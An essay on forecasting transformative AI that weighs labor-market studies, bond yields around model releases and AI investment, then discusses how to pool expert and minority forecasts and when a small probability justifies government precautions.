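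The strongest evidence that AI is reducing employment is Stanford's "Canaries" study. In the August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. But the update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", so even they see no general loss of work.

Other studies have found smaller effects on the labor market. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) matched surveys of Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations with official records and found almost no effect of chatbots on pay or hours. The Budget Lab at Yale's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix of American occupations had been changing slightly faster than in earlier periods, but that this faster change began before ChatGPT's release.

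These studies can all be right. A firm that expects to need fewer programmers will usually stop hiring graduates before it dismisses anyone, and graduates are too few to move national figures much. Technology companies also cut back on hiring after interest rates rose in 2022, just as ChatGPT arrived, so the two causes are hard to separate. Either way, we can't tell from the gap for young workers whether AI will take over a fifth of office work or nearly all of it.

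### More code but few more products

AI's economic value should appear first in software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

A bottleneck could produce this pattern. Suppose that writing code is a share *s* of the work behind a release, and that AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast while design, testing and review take as long as before. The number of releases is then multiplied by

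1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/2.8).

If *s* is 36%, releases rise by 30%. Even if writing code took no time, they would rise by only 56%. I chose 36% to fit the result, but it is plausible because programmers spend much of their day on other things.

The downloads suggest that demand is a further limit, since people want only so many apps. Some of the extra releases may be small updates that nobody was waiting for. People also need time to discover new products, so downloads might still catch up with releases.

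Firms outside software have a similar problem. Agrawal and colleagues summarise a model in which AI can solve hard, unusual problems, but managers are slow to use it because they have designed most workflows to keep such problems from arising. For example, an insurer gains little from giving its claims clerks a highly capable AI assistant if they only process a short, standard form. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share seeing any effect on profits stayed at 37%.

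The coding study can't refute short timelines, because people who hold them expect AI that can also do the design, testing and review. But it is a good reason not to equate more code with more output, as many people do when they quote Anthropic's 80% figure.

### Why a coming boom should raise interest rates

Bond prices might reveal what investors expect long before the economy changes. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors expected either very fast growth or human extinction, real interest rates would be high. A real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. In the simplest version of the theory,

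*r* = *ρ* + *γg*.

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person. *ρ* measures how much people discount the future just because it is later, and *γ* measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people consume more. If *γ* is 1, someone who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much.

If *γ* is 1 and people start to expect growth of 10% instead of 2%, the real interest rate rises by eight percentage points. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save and might prefer to borrow now. When most people feel this way, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract a loan. Economists usually put *γ* between 0.5 and 5, so the rise could be anywhere from four to 40 points.

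Expecting a catastrophe also raises interest rates, because savings are of no use to people who die before they can spend them. A 5% chance of extinction each year adds about five percentage points to *ρ*, and so to the interest rate. In a January 2023 blog post, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, and concluded that transformative AI was probably a long way off, or that markets were badly wrong.

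Chow and colleagues also compared interest rates with professional forecasts of growth and inflation in 89 countries, and found that higher expected growth went with higher real rates. This supports the theory for ordinary growth rates. Its prediction for explosive growth is an extrapolation, because no country was forecast to grow at 30% a year for a decade.

### What a minority forecast would do to yields

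Eight points is the effect if everyone is sure of the boom and it starts at once. A bond's price is an average over everything that might happen, so a small chance of a boom has much less effect. If each dollar repaid in *T* years is worth less in a boom because interest rates would be higher by a total of *D* over the period, a probability *p* of the boom raises the yield by

−ln(1 − *p* + *p*e^(−*D*)) / *T*.

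For this table I assumed that *γ* is 1 and that a boom would raise growth by eight points from the sixth year onwards.

| Probability of the boom | Rise in the 10-year real yield | Rise in the 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| 30% | 1.0 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 1.8 points | 1.9 points |
| 100% | 4.0 points | 6.7 points |

Even if a boom made a 30-year bond worthless, a 14% chance of one would cut the bond's price by only 14%, which would raise its yield by about half a percentage point. Deficits and inflation scares can easily move yields by that much. Bond yields can therefore show that investors are not confident of a boom, but they are a poor way to tell whether investors see a 14% chance of one or none.

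### Where yields are now

US Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) are government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields are real interest rates. The ten-year yield was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). At an auction in November, ten-year TIPS sold at the highest real yield since July 2002, according to a German market report, *Inflationsgeschützte US-Anleihen* (2026). TIPSWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) reports that 30-year TIPS sold at their highest real yield since 2001.

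*US-Staatsanleihen* (2026), another German report, notes that yields on ordinary ten-year Treasury bonds rose by about one percentage point in the year to December. Higher expected inflation can't explain the rise, because the inflation rate implied by November's TIPS auction was the lowest at such an auction since January 2021. If AI were the only cause, a one-point rise would correspond to a 30% chance of a boom in the table above.

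Expectations of transformative AI almost certainly aren't the only cause of high real yields. In October 2001, when hardly anyone expected transformative AI, 30-year TIPS sold at a yield of 3.465%, well above today's. TIPSWatch attributes most of the 2026 rise to an inflation shock. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links high real yields to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. The rating agency Fitch estimates that financially sound American companies outside finance sold about $940 billion of bonds from January to October 2026, a third more than a year earlier. That borrowing can push up interest rates even if every investor expects ordinary growth.

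Robin Brooks, an economist who blames government deficits for high bond yields, used a fall in AI shares to test whether AI spending was pushing yields up. He reasoned that if it was, yields should have dropped in early November 2026, when investors began to worry about tighter rules for data centres. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) found that they barely moved. But one week is a small sample, and *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) reports that ten-year yields fell by 0.09 points during another scare, on 15 October, despite two bad inflation reports.

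Central bankers disagree even about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, has raised his estimate of the long-run real interest rate because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, now its chair, thinks AI will hold down prices and so allow lower rates. To test whether AI has pushed up the long-run rate, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, added up changes in the estimated rate over three-day windows around AI news. The rate has risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in those windows. Budget news accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle.

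### Yields around model releases

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, had already found the same odd pattern. They tracked bond yields from six weeks before to six weeks after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. Under the simple theory, yields should have risen if the new models made investors expect a boom.

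Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years to see whether this could be chance. Measured over three weeks either side of a release, changes as extreme as the real ones came up about 4% of the time, after allowing for the number of bonds tested. Over six weeks either side, they came up 13% of the time, which is much less convincing.

They then sorted the releases by how forecasts on Metaculus moved around them. Forecasters moved their median date for general AI earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 that brought good news about AI progress. The result held when any single release was left out, and it looked similar in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The S&P 500 and the share price of the chip company Nvidia mostly showed no unusual movement.

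Read literally, the simple theory implies that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or about 1.5 points over all 30 releases. It is hard to believe that better AI made investors that much gloomier. Alternatively, each release lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points, which would be a strange response to faster progress.

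Andrews and Farboodi doubt these readings too, and discuss several others. AI might make the rich richer, and the rich save more of their income. Or faster growth might improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, as Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, though the price of insurance against an American default didn't move in a way that supports this. The type of model may also matter, since Daniel Björkegren found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

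The study is good evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI. The data aren't enough to answer the harder question in its title, because falling yields could mean that investors expect less growth, more inequality or safer government debt.

### What AI investment and share prices imply

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from 2025, according to *Financial Times* figures reported by Tom's Hardware. That is a little over 2% of American GDP, though the companies spend some of it abroad. People often take such sums as proof that the companies expect transformative AI.

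Suppose the equipment lasts five years and investors want a return of 10% a year. Each year's $725 billion of investment then has to earn about $190 billion a year after running costs. If the companies kept investing at this rate, they would eventually need about $950 billion a year from customers around the world, or roughly 3% of American GDP. AI would have to become one of the world's largest industries, but the economy wouldn't have to grow at 10% a year.

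The companies also aren't investing as if they were certain of explosive growth. Cunningham notes that Epoch AI's growth model puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at about $25 trillion, some 60 times what the four companies spent. The model leaves out the need to persuade lenders and wait for power stations, so practical limits explain part of the gap. Even so, current spending is closer to what a large ordinary industry would justify.

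Share prices are harder to interpret than bonds. Chow and colleagues point out that faster growth raises future profits but also raises the interest rate investors use to discount them, while a risk of extinction lowers the value of every company. In September 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. An investor might pay that because she is confident that OpenAI will be a very profitable software company, or because she thinks it has a 10% chance of soon being worth $14 trillion and will otherwise be worth nothing.

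### Could bond investors be wrong?

The interest-rate argument assumes that someone who knows better than the market can profit by trading on that knowledge, and that the trading will correct the price. This is difficult in practice. An investor who is sure of a boom in 2033 could sell 30-year bonds short, which means borrowing them, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. But if yields first fell by one percentage point, the price of a 30-year bond that pays everything at the end would rise by about 35%, and her lenders would demand more money. She could go bankrupt years before the boom, even if she was right that it was coming.

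The reward is also unattractive to an investor who bets on transformative AI, because she can't collect if AI kills everyone, and if it makes everyone rich, she wins money when she needs it least. Pension funds and foreign central banks buy Treasury bonds for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, and they have far more money than the people who expect a boom.

Investors may also have misjudged AI, as many forecasters did. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations hadn't shown up in interest rates. But someone who thinks investors are underestimating AI has at least one inexpensive way to act on that belief, which is to take out a long fixed-rate mortgage. If only a few people in Silicon Valley are borrowing as much as they can, the rest may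 be less sure of their growth expectations than they sound.

The theory itself may be wrong about AI. Great uncertainty about growth makes people save more, which lowers interest rates, although with *γ* at 1 the standard deviation of growth would have to be about 40 percentage points to cancel an eight-point rise in rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also argues that "economic growth" isn't really one thing. If growth brings new goods, such as a treatment that adds ten healthy years, people may want money in the future as much as ever and have no reason to save less.

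Inequality is a more serious problem for the argument. A bookkeeper who expects AI to take her job has good reason to save, even if she expects a boom, because the gains will go to people who own shares. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) cites a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. If he is right, even very low yields wouldn't show that investors rule out transformative AI.

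### Which observations separate the two views

Most of the evidence so far is what one would expect in 2026 whether AI turns out to be another electricity or another Industrial Revolution. This includes higher test scores, AI-written code, weak effects on productivity, fewer jobs for graduates and heavy investment. Real yields of nearly 3% also fit both views, though they count against the idea that investors are already confident of a boom.

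Wages and research output should separate the views better. AI Frontiers argues that if AI is moving from easy tasks to hard ones, pay gaps between occupations should shrink faster than retraining could explain. If copywriters' pay falls while nurses and electricians keep theirs, AI is probably still limited to easy tasks. If AI is speeding up discovery in general, research output should start to grow with computing power instead of the number of researchers. In May 2026, the pay gaps weren't shrinking, patents per American researcher weren't clearly rising, and drug approvals took as long as before.

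AI Frontiers therefore judged that the evidence so far favoured the sceptics. That seems right for the economic data, but only slightly, because most people with short timelines never expected these figures to move by 2026. They did expect AI's abilities to keep growing quickly, and they have been right. The same figures would be much stronger evidence against them in 2030 if AI could by then do work that takes a programmer a year, and pay and research output still looked as they do now.

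## How much weight a minority forecast deserves

The data so far fit both views, so anyone estimating the probability of transformative AI has to decide how much to trust other people's forecasts. That probability alone doesn't determine what to do, because an event can be worth preparing for even if it probably won't happen.

### The case for siding with the majority

Groups can be much more reliable than their members. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will then be right about 98% of the time. An outsider who can't judge the arguments would do well to side with the majority, even if a few people in the minority seem brilliant.

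The majority on growth also includes most people who study growth for a living. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) describes complete deference to an expert. If a weather forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, you do too, because you trust both her information and her judgement. But if you have secretly seeded the clouds, and she gives a 5% chance because she doesn't know, you should think rain is more likely than she does. You can still use her judgement by asking what chance she would give if she knew about the seeding.

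Economists' growth forecasts need the same adjustment. Karger and colleagues surveyed economists before METR reported that AI development at Anthropic had sped up. Someone who defers to those economists should ask what they would forecast after reading that report. They probably wouldn't forecast much more growth, since the economists on LEAP's panel gave rapid progress twice the probability that they did and still forecast 2.5% growth.

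Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable, because experts sometimes go wrong in ways that even an outsider can see. If a weather forecaster predicted a rain of eggplants, you would conclude that she had lost her mind. Each side in the dispute over AI is tempted to dismiss the other's forecast in the same way, and would then learn nothing from it.

### Should equals split the difference?

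Philosophers have mostly studied a simpler case, in which two people disagree despite having the same evidence and being equally good at judging it. On the equal-weight view, which Elga and David Christensen defend, each should give the other's opinion as much weight as her own. Jehle and Fitelson's *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?* (2009) quotes Christensen's example of five friends who add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split it evenly. If you work out $43 each and an equally numerate friend gets $45, you have no good reason to be surer of your own answer.

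Elga argues for this view by imagining that you and a friend keep disagreeing over which horse won a race. If you could reasonably be 70% sure of being right each time just because the opinion was yours, you would conclude after many races that you were a much better judge than your friend, although you had learned only that the two of you disagree.

The equal-weight view becomes harder to accept when many people are involved. If 99 other people, all as competent as you, have studied a question, the view implies that your own careful work should count for only a hundredth of your final opinion, so you could have just polled them instead. Weatherson (2013) also points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that competent philosophers reject the view, so by its own standard anyone who believes it has to become less sure of it.

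Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal-weight view disregards the evidence people started with. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%. You read it correctly, but a colleague misreads it and says 80%. On the equal-weight view, you should both move to 50%, even though the evidence still supports 20%. Or suppose the evidence supports 30%, but you say 70% and your colleague says 90%. The view would seem to imply that you both become reasonable by moving to 80%, even though you both misread the evidence.

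Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, counts both the original evidence and the fact that other people read it differently. A mathematician who has found a valid proof should still lose some confidence if one colleague after another tells her it is wrong, because she can't be certain that she hasn't made a mistake. The weight of opinion relative to evidence isn't fixed, and opinion counts for more when the evidence is thin or when many people have judged it separately. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* answers Kelly by defending something close to the original equal weight view.

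The dispute makes little difference to someone who hasn't studied the evidence on AI, because she has little to go on besides other people's opinions. It matters more to someone who has, for example, checked Acemoglu's calculation and found that its inputs describe the AI of 2023. Kelly would let her count that against Acemoglu's estimate, no matter how many economists repeat it.

The two camps also have different evidence, so they aren't what philosophers call epistemic peers. Anthropic's staff have used models that nobody outside the company has seen, and an economist who has spent years studying hospitals knows things about them that few programmers do. Averaging their forecasts would lose some of what each camp knows.

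### Splitting the question

A forecast of AI's economic effects is unavoidably a joint forecast, as Karger and colleagues put it, about what AI will be able to do and how it will spread through the economy. Few people are expert in both. One remedy is to split the question:

chance of transformation = chance of capable AI × chance that capable AI transforms the economy.

This leaves out the small chance that less capable AI will transform the economy anyway. The table uses invented figures to show the results when different people answer the two parts.

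| Who answers | AI can do most cognitive work by 2031 | If so, it transforms the economy by 2036 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist on both parts | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |
| AI researcher on both parts | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| AI researcher on the first, economist on the second | 60% | 10% | 6% |

The combined answer, 6%, is four times the economist's and a fifth of the AI researcher's. Someone who thinks each understands their own subject best should prefer it to the 16% that comes from averaging their overall forecasts.

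AI researchers and skilled forecasters are the obvious people to ask about capabilities, though cautious forecasts of AI test scores have repeatedly been too low. For the economic effects, it makes sense to ask economists who study growth and people who know how hospitals, courts and building sites adopt new equipment. But their experience is of ordinary technologies. An economist who forecasts next year's growth has decades of similar years to learn from, while nobody has seen an economy in which machines do most of the thinking. Economists therefore deserve less deference on the effects of such machines than on their usual questions. Unfortunately, the survey found that most of the disagreement was about those effects.

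The two answers may be based on incompatible assumptions. The AI researcher may mean a system that does well in tests, while the economist imagines one that already works reliably in offices. They may also assume different paths of AI progress. If AI masters cognitive work by 2031, it will probably have done so by taking over much of AI research, and by 2036 it could be far more capable still. An economist told only about 2031 might assume that AI stays at that level.

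When a respondent's conditional and unconditional forecasts conflicted, Karger's team wrote back and offered a chance to revise them. That isn't possible when a forecast combines answers from an AI researcher and an economist who have never spoken. The best substitute is to give both the same detailed description of the AI and ask the economist to assume it arrives in the way the AI researcher expects.

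A forecaster can also split a question too finely. Suppose transformative AI requires five steps, and a sceptic gives each a 50% chance. Multiplying these gives about 3%. But each step may become more likely once the earlier ones have happened, because cheap and capable AI attracts investment and political support. If the first step has a 50% chance and each later one has an 80% chance given the steps before it, the result is about 20%.

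### Counting sources instead of people

Kelly writes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". The 98% success rate of the 101 people depended on their making their mistakes independently. If they had all copied one person's answer, they would have been right only as often as that person, 60% of the time.

Kelly borrows an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that Oxford graduates of his generation nearly all accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while Harvard graduates mostly rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe this was a coincidence. The students had learned their views from their teachers. Kelly doesn't think this was foolish, since a good teacher may well judge the arguments better than her students can. But once you know what the teacher thinks, you learn hardly anything more from the students' agreement.

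People's opinions can also be dependent even if they have never met. *Independent opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) distinguishes four meanings of independence, and which one applies depends on what evidence people share and how they influence each other. For example, two economists may both have learned from the history of electricity that adoption takes decades. If AI spreads faster, they will both be wrong for the same reason.

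A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the correlation between any two people's errors is *ρ*, then averaging *n* forecasts is only as good as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Nobody has measured *ρ* for forecasts of transformative AI. If it were 0.3 among the 69 economists in the survey, they would count for about three independent economists, and adding thousands more would never bring the number to four. If it were 0.5 among seven AI safety researchers from the same fellowship programme, they would count for fewer than two. The economists' advantage in numbers would shrink from about ten to one to less than two to one.

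The right way to combine forecasts also depends on whether they rest on the same evidence. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from a Georgetown University research centre, Lohn (2026) imagines two experts who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If they have read the same articles, he recommends a kind of averaging that gives about 17%. If they have separate evidence, one of his methods gives only 4%, because each has found different reasons to doubt a catastrophe and those reasons add up.

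That 4% assumes that both experts started at 50%. Suppose they started at 2% instead, because such events are rare. Then each has found evidence *for* a catastrophe, and combining their evidence gives 68%. The two forecasts haven't changed, so combining independent forecasts properly requires knowing what each person would have said before seeing any evidence, and surveys rarely collect that information.

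### Updating and pooling

Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence on a forecast. It is simplest with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the forecast is true than if it is false. Suppose someone gives transformative AI a 14% chance, which is the economists' average for the rapid scenario and is used here only as a convenient starting point. She watches whether the Epoch Capabilities Index speeds up sharply in 2027. She thinks this has a 60% chance of happening if transformative AI is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't.

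If the index speeds up, the likelihood ratio is 60/20 = 3. Her odds rise from 0.163 to 0.488, and her probability from 14% to 33%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 40/80 = 1/2, and her probability falls to 7.5%. The figures are invented, but they show that a fairly informative observation can leave a minority forecast well short of 50%.

She gives the index a 26% chance of speeding up, so her forecast has a 26% chance of rising to 33% and a 74% chance of falling to 7.5%. The average, weighted by those chances, is 14%, which is her current forecast. A consistent forecaster's current probability always equals the weighted average of the probabilities she might hold later, so if she is sure that next year's AI will convince her, she should be convinced already.

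The most common mistake is to count the same evidence several times. Three observations with a ratio of 3 each would take her from 14% to 81% if they were independent. But if a new model passes three tests because of a single improvement in training, the second and third results add little, and the right answer may be close to 33%.

Pooling is a separate problem, because it combines two people's forecasts instead of one person's forecast and a new fact. Suppose one forecaster says 14% and another 60%. The simple average is 37%. The alternative is to average their log-odds, where

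log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

That gives −1.82 for 14% and 0.41 for 60%. The average is −0.70, which converts back to 33%. The method hardly matters here. But if the first forecaster had said 1%, the simple average would be about 30% and the log-odds average would be 11%.

The advantage of averaging log-odds is that you get the same result whether you pool the forecasts before or after hearing the news. Suppose both forecasters learn that the index has sped up, and agree that the likelihood ratio is 3. Averaging their log-odds gives 60% either way, while the simple average gives 64% if they pool first and 57% if they update first. The drawback is that one person who is completely certain can dictate the result, since a probability of zero has infinitely negative log-odds. Simple averaging is safer if some forecasters may be dogmatic.

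Neither method settles how much weight each side should get. If nine people say 14% and one says 60%, averaging the people gives about 19%, while averaging the two camps gives 37%. Averaging the camps would be reasonable if the nine had all relied on one argument and the tenth on a different, equally good one. It would give the minority far too much weight if the nine had each worked out their own answer.

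### When a small chance justifies preparation

Weather forecasters have a rule for deciding when to act on an uncertain forecast. A precaution that costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L* is worth taking when the probability of bad weather is above *C*/*L*. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, published by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, Palmer and Richardson give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the possible loss. A user should take it whenever the chance of bad weather is more than 10%. She usually won't have needed it, but she will still save money in the long run.

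Most precautions prevent only part of the loss. If *e* is the share they prevent, the rule becomes

act if *p* > *C* / (*e* × *L*).

The table applies it to three ways a government might prepare for transformative AI. The figures are invented, except that the retraining cost is based on $25,000 a year for two years, as in the policy most economists in the survey supported.

| Measure | Cost | Loss it prevents if AI transforms the economy | Worth doing above |
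|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly statistics on the work firms give to AI | $0.1 billion | $5 billion | 2% |
| Faster payment of unemployment benefits | $2 billion | $20 billion | 10% |
| Retraining a million office workers in advance | $50 billion | $100 billion | 50% |

Someone who gives transformative AI a 14% chance should support the first two measures and oppose the third, at least for now, even if she doesn't believe that it is coming. But if faster payment prevented only half as much loss as she thought, the threshold for supporting it would rise to 20%, and she should oppose it too. So a 14% chance is never enough to justify a policy, because anyone proposing one also has to show that it would work.

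Waiting can be better than either acting now or refusing to act. Suppose a measure costs $20 billion and would prevent $100 billion in losses. If the risk is 14%, the measure loses $6 billion on average. But the government could watch the Epoch index for a year and pay only if it speeds up. There is a 26% chance of that, in which case the risk would be 33% and the measure would be worth about $13 billion. The option to wait is therefore worth about $3 billion. This assumes the measure would still work if started a year later, which isn't true of precautions that take ten years to build.

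The rule also treats every dollar alike, which is wrong when a loss would ruin someone. The University of Utah lecture notes *Meteorology 5540* warn that the chance of a catastrophe may be small enough to fall below the threshold, yet the catastrophe could still bankrupt someone who ignored it. A translator might face a 14% chance of losing $20,000 and be able to avoid it for $3,000. The average loss is $2,800, so under the rule she shouldn't pay. But if losing $20,000 would also mean losing her house, she probably should.

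### The cost of false alarms

Even if 14% is the right probability, a precaution will turn out to be unnecessary about six times in seven. It will then look like a mistake even if it wasn't one, and people may pay less attention to the next warning.

Roulston and Smith (2004) extended the weather forecasters' rule to account for false alarms making people less likely to comply. In that case, it can be better to warn people only when the probability is somewhat above *C*/*L*. The higher threshold helps most when users are moderately intolerant of false alarms and forecasters are often very confident. Well-founded confidence is rare with AI, so a government that waited until it was 90% sure of transformative AI might never issue a warning in time to help.

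Some false alarms would do harm. A student who took Hinton's advice in 2016 and avoided radiology would have given up a career in which hospitals still need people. If a government told office workers in 2027 to find other work and nothing much had happened by 2032, they would be less likely to listen to a second warning in 2033, which might be correct. Strict rules introduced to prepare for a boom that never came could also keep useful medical software from patients.

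Giving the probability can limit this damage. Roulston and Smith note that a forecaster who says only that an event will happen makes hidden assumptions about her audience's costs, losses and patience. A 14% chance of transformative AI might persuade a student to choose a broader degree without persuading a surgeon to retire, whereas telling both "AI will take your job" gives them the same advice.

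### Are these probabilities good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread about as slowly as earlier technologies, object to basing policy on the most alarming of these numbers, the probabilities of human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they write that we can estimate the risk from asteroids because we have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Extinction by AI has no comparable past cases and no reliable theory behind it, so forecasters can only offer their own judgement, or "feelings dressed up as numbers".

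Those judgements differ widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower. Narayanan and Kapoor found that participants' reasons for their forecasts were mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

A good track record wouldn't show whom to believe, because ordinary scoring hardly penalises people who exaggerate very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability. One reports it exactly, and the other does too, except that he never says less than 1%. They calculate that each would have to make about a trillion forecasts for us to be 95% sure that the first would get the better Brier score.

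They also argue that a government, unlike someone betting on a horse, owes people reasons they could accept when it restricts what they may do. A number that the forecasters can't explain isn't such a reason.

Much of this doesn't apply to transformative AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects can be useful, and that preparing for economic disruption needs less justification than restricting AI development. Larger probabilities are also much easier to check. If a forecaster gives 14% to each of a series of independent events whose true probability is 5%, then after about 65 forecasts there is a 95% chance that someone who says 5% will have a better score. That number is manageable, but hardly anyone has yet scored even a few forecasts of AI's economic effects.

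Definitions remain a problem. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a Metaculus forecast that gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with it, but only because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams, which they think is weak evidence of whether AI can replace workers. A policymaker who saw only the 96% could easily have misread it.

One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, the two can't be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary or that it would increase the risk, yet they claim both. The cost–loss rule supports a similar reply. A government that turns down a precaution costing a tenth of the loss it would prevent is acting as though the probability of that loss were below 10%, even if it refuses to estimate it, and the refusal makes that assumption harder to criticise.

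Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the two choices aren't symmetrical, because those who want to limit other people's freedom carry the burden of proof. This is a good argument against using a guess to justify banning a kind of software, but a poor one against collecting better statistics, which restricts nobody.

Their worry about huge losses is harder to dismiss. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, the threshold *C*/*L* falls to zero, and any precaution becomes worthwhile at any probability, even one with no evidence behind it. The rule is useful only when losses are finite and we can roughly estimate them. Lost jobs and incomes meet that condition, so someone who wants to prepare for transformative AI can make an ordinary economic case, and will probably persuade more people by leaving out extinction.

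Policymakers may also misunderstand the numbers. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor think that figure is about a thousand times too high for an optimist.

Lohn would keep the probability but have policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. He compares the problem to rolling a six-sided die when you have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. You know that between one and four of the sides have a star. One in three is a reasonable estimate, but it doesn't show that you haven't seen half the die.

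In the same way, one person may say 14% because she has studied the adoption of technology for twenty years, and another because he has no idea and 14% sounds cautious. A surprising result should change his forecast much more than hers. If most forecasters were like him, paying for better evidence would be wiser than acting on their average. Lohn admits that the answers to his questions would also be attempts to quantify the unknowable, and might be less accurate than ordinary probabilities because people have had less practice giving them.

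### Measures that make sense on either view

Policymakers often don't need a precise probability. Suppose a policymaker can say only that the chance of transformative AI within ten years is between 5% and 40%. On the figures in the table of precautions, the statistics are worthwhile at any probability in that range, while the retraining never is. Only the decision about unemployment benefits depends on which forecast in that range is right, so it would be sensible to limit debate about the forecast to that decision.

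Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Such policies are easier to find than the dispute suggests, because many precautions have other uses. Faster unemployment payments, for example, would help in any recession. If they saved $1.5 billion over ten ordinary years, the possibility of transformative AI would have to justify only $0.5 billion of the $2 billion cost, and the threshold would fall from 10% to less than 3%. If they saved more than $2 billion, they would be worth having even if transformative AI were impossible.

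A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor asked whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is *high*. A measure can be worthwhile under both forecasts but far too small under one of them. For example, a benefits system built for recessions supports people until they find new work. It might not cope if about 10 million jobs never came back, roughly the loss economists expect AI to cause by 2050 if progress is rapid. A government that adopted only the measures everyone agreed on would in practice be betting on the majority forecast.

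Congress could partly prepare in case the minority forecast is right by deciding now how to respond later. For example, it could pass a law that raised unemployment benefits automatically if labour-force participation fell by two percentage points within a year. Economists who expect growth of 2.5% could support the law because it would probably cost little, and people who expect transformative AI soon could support it because they expect it to be needed. Events other than AI would sometimes trigger the increase. The pandemic would have done so in the spring of 2020, when participation fell by about three points, but people who had lost their jobs needed the money then too.
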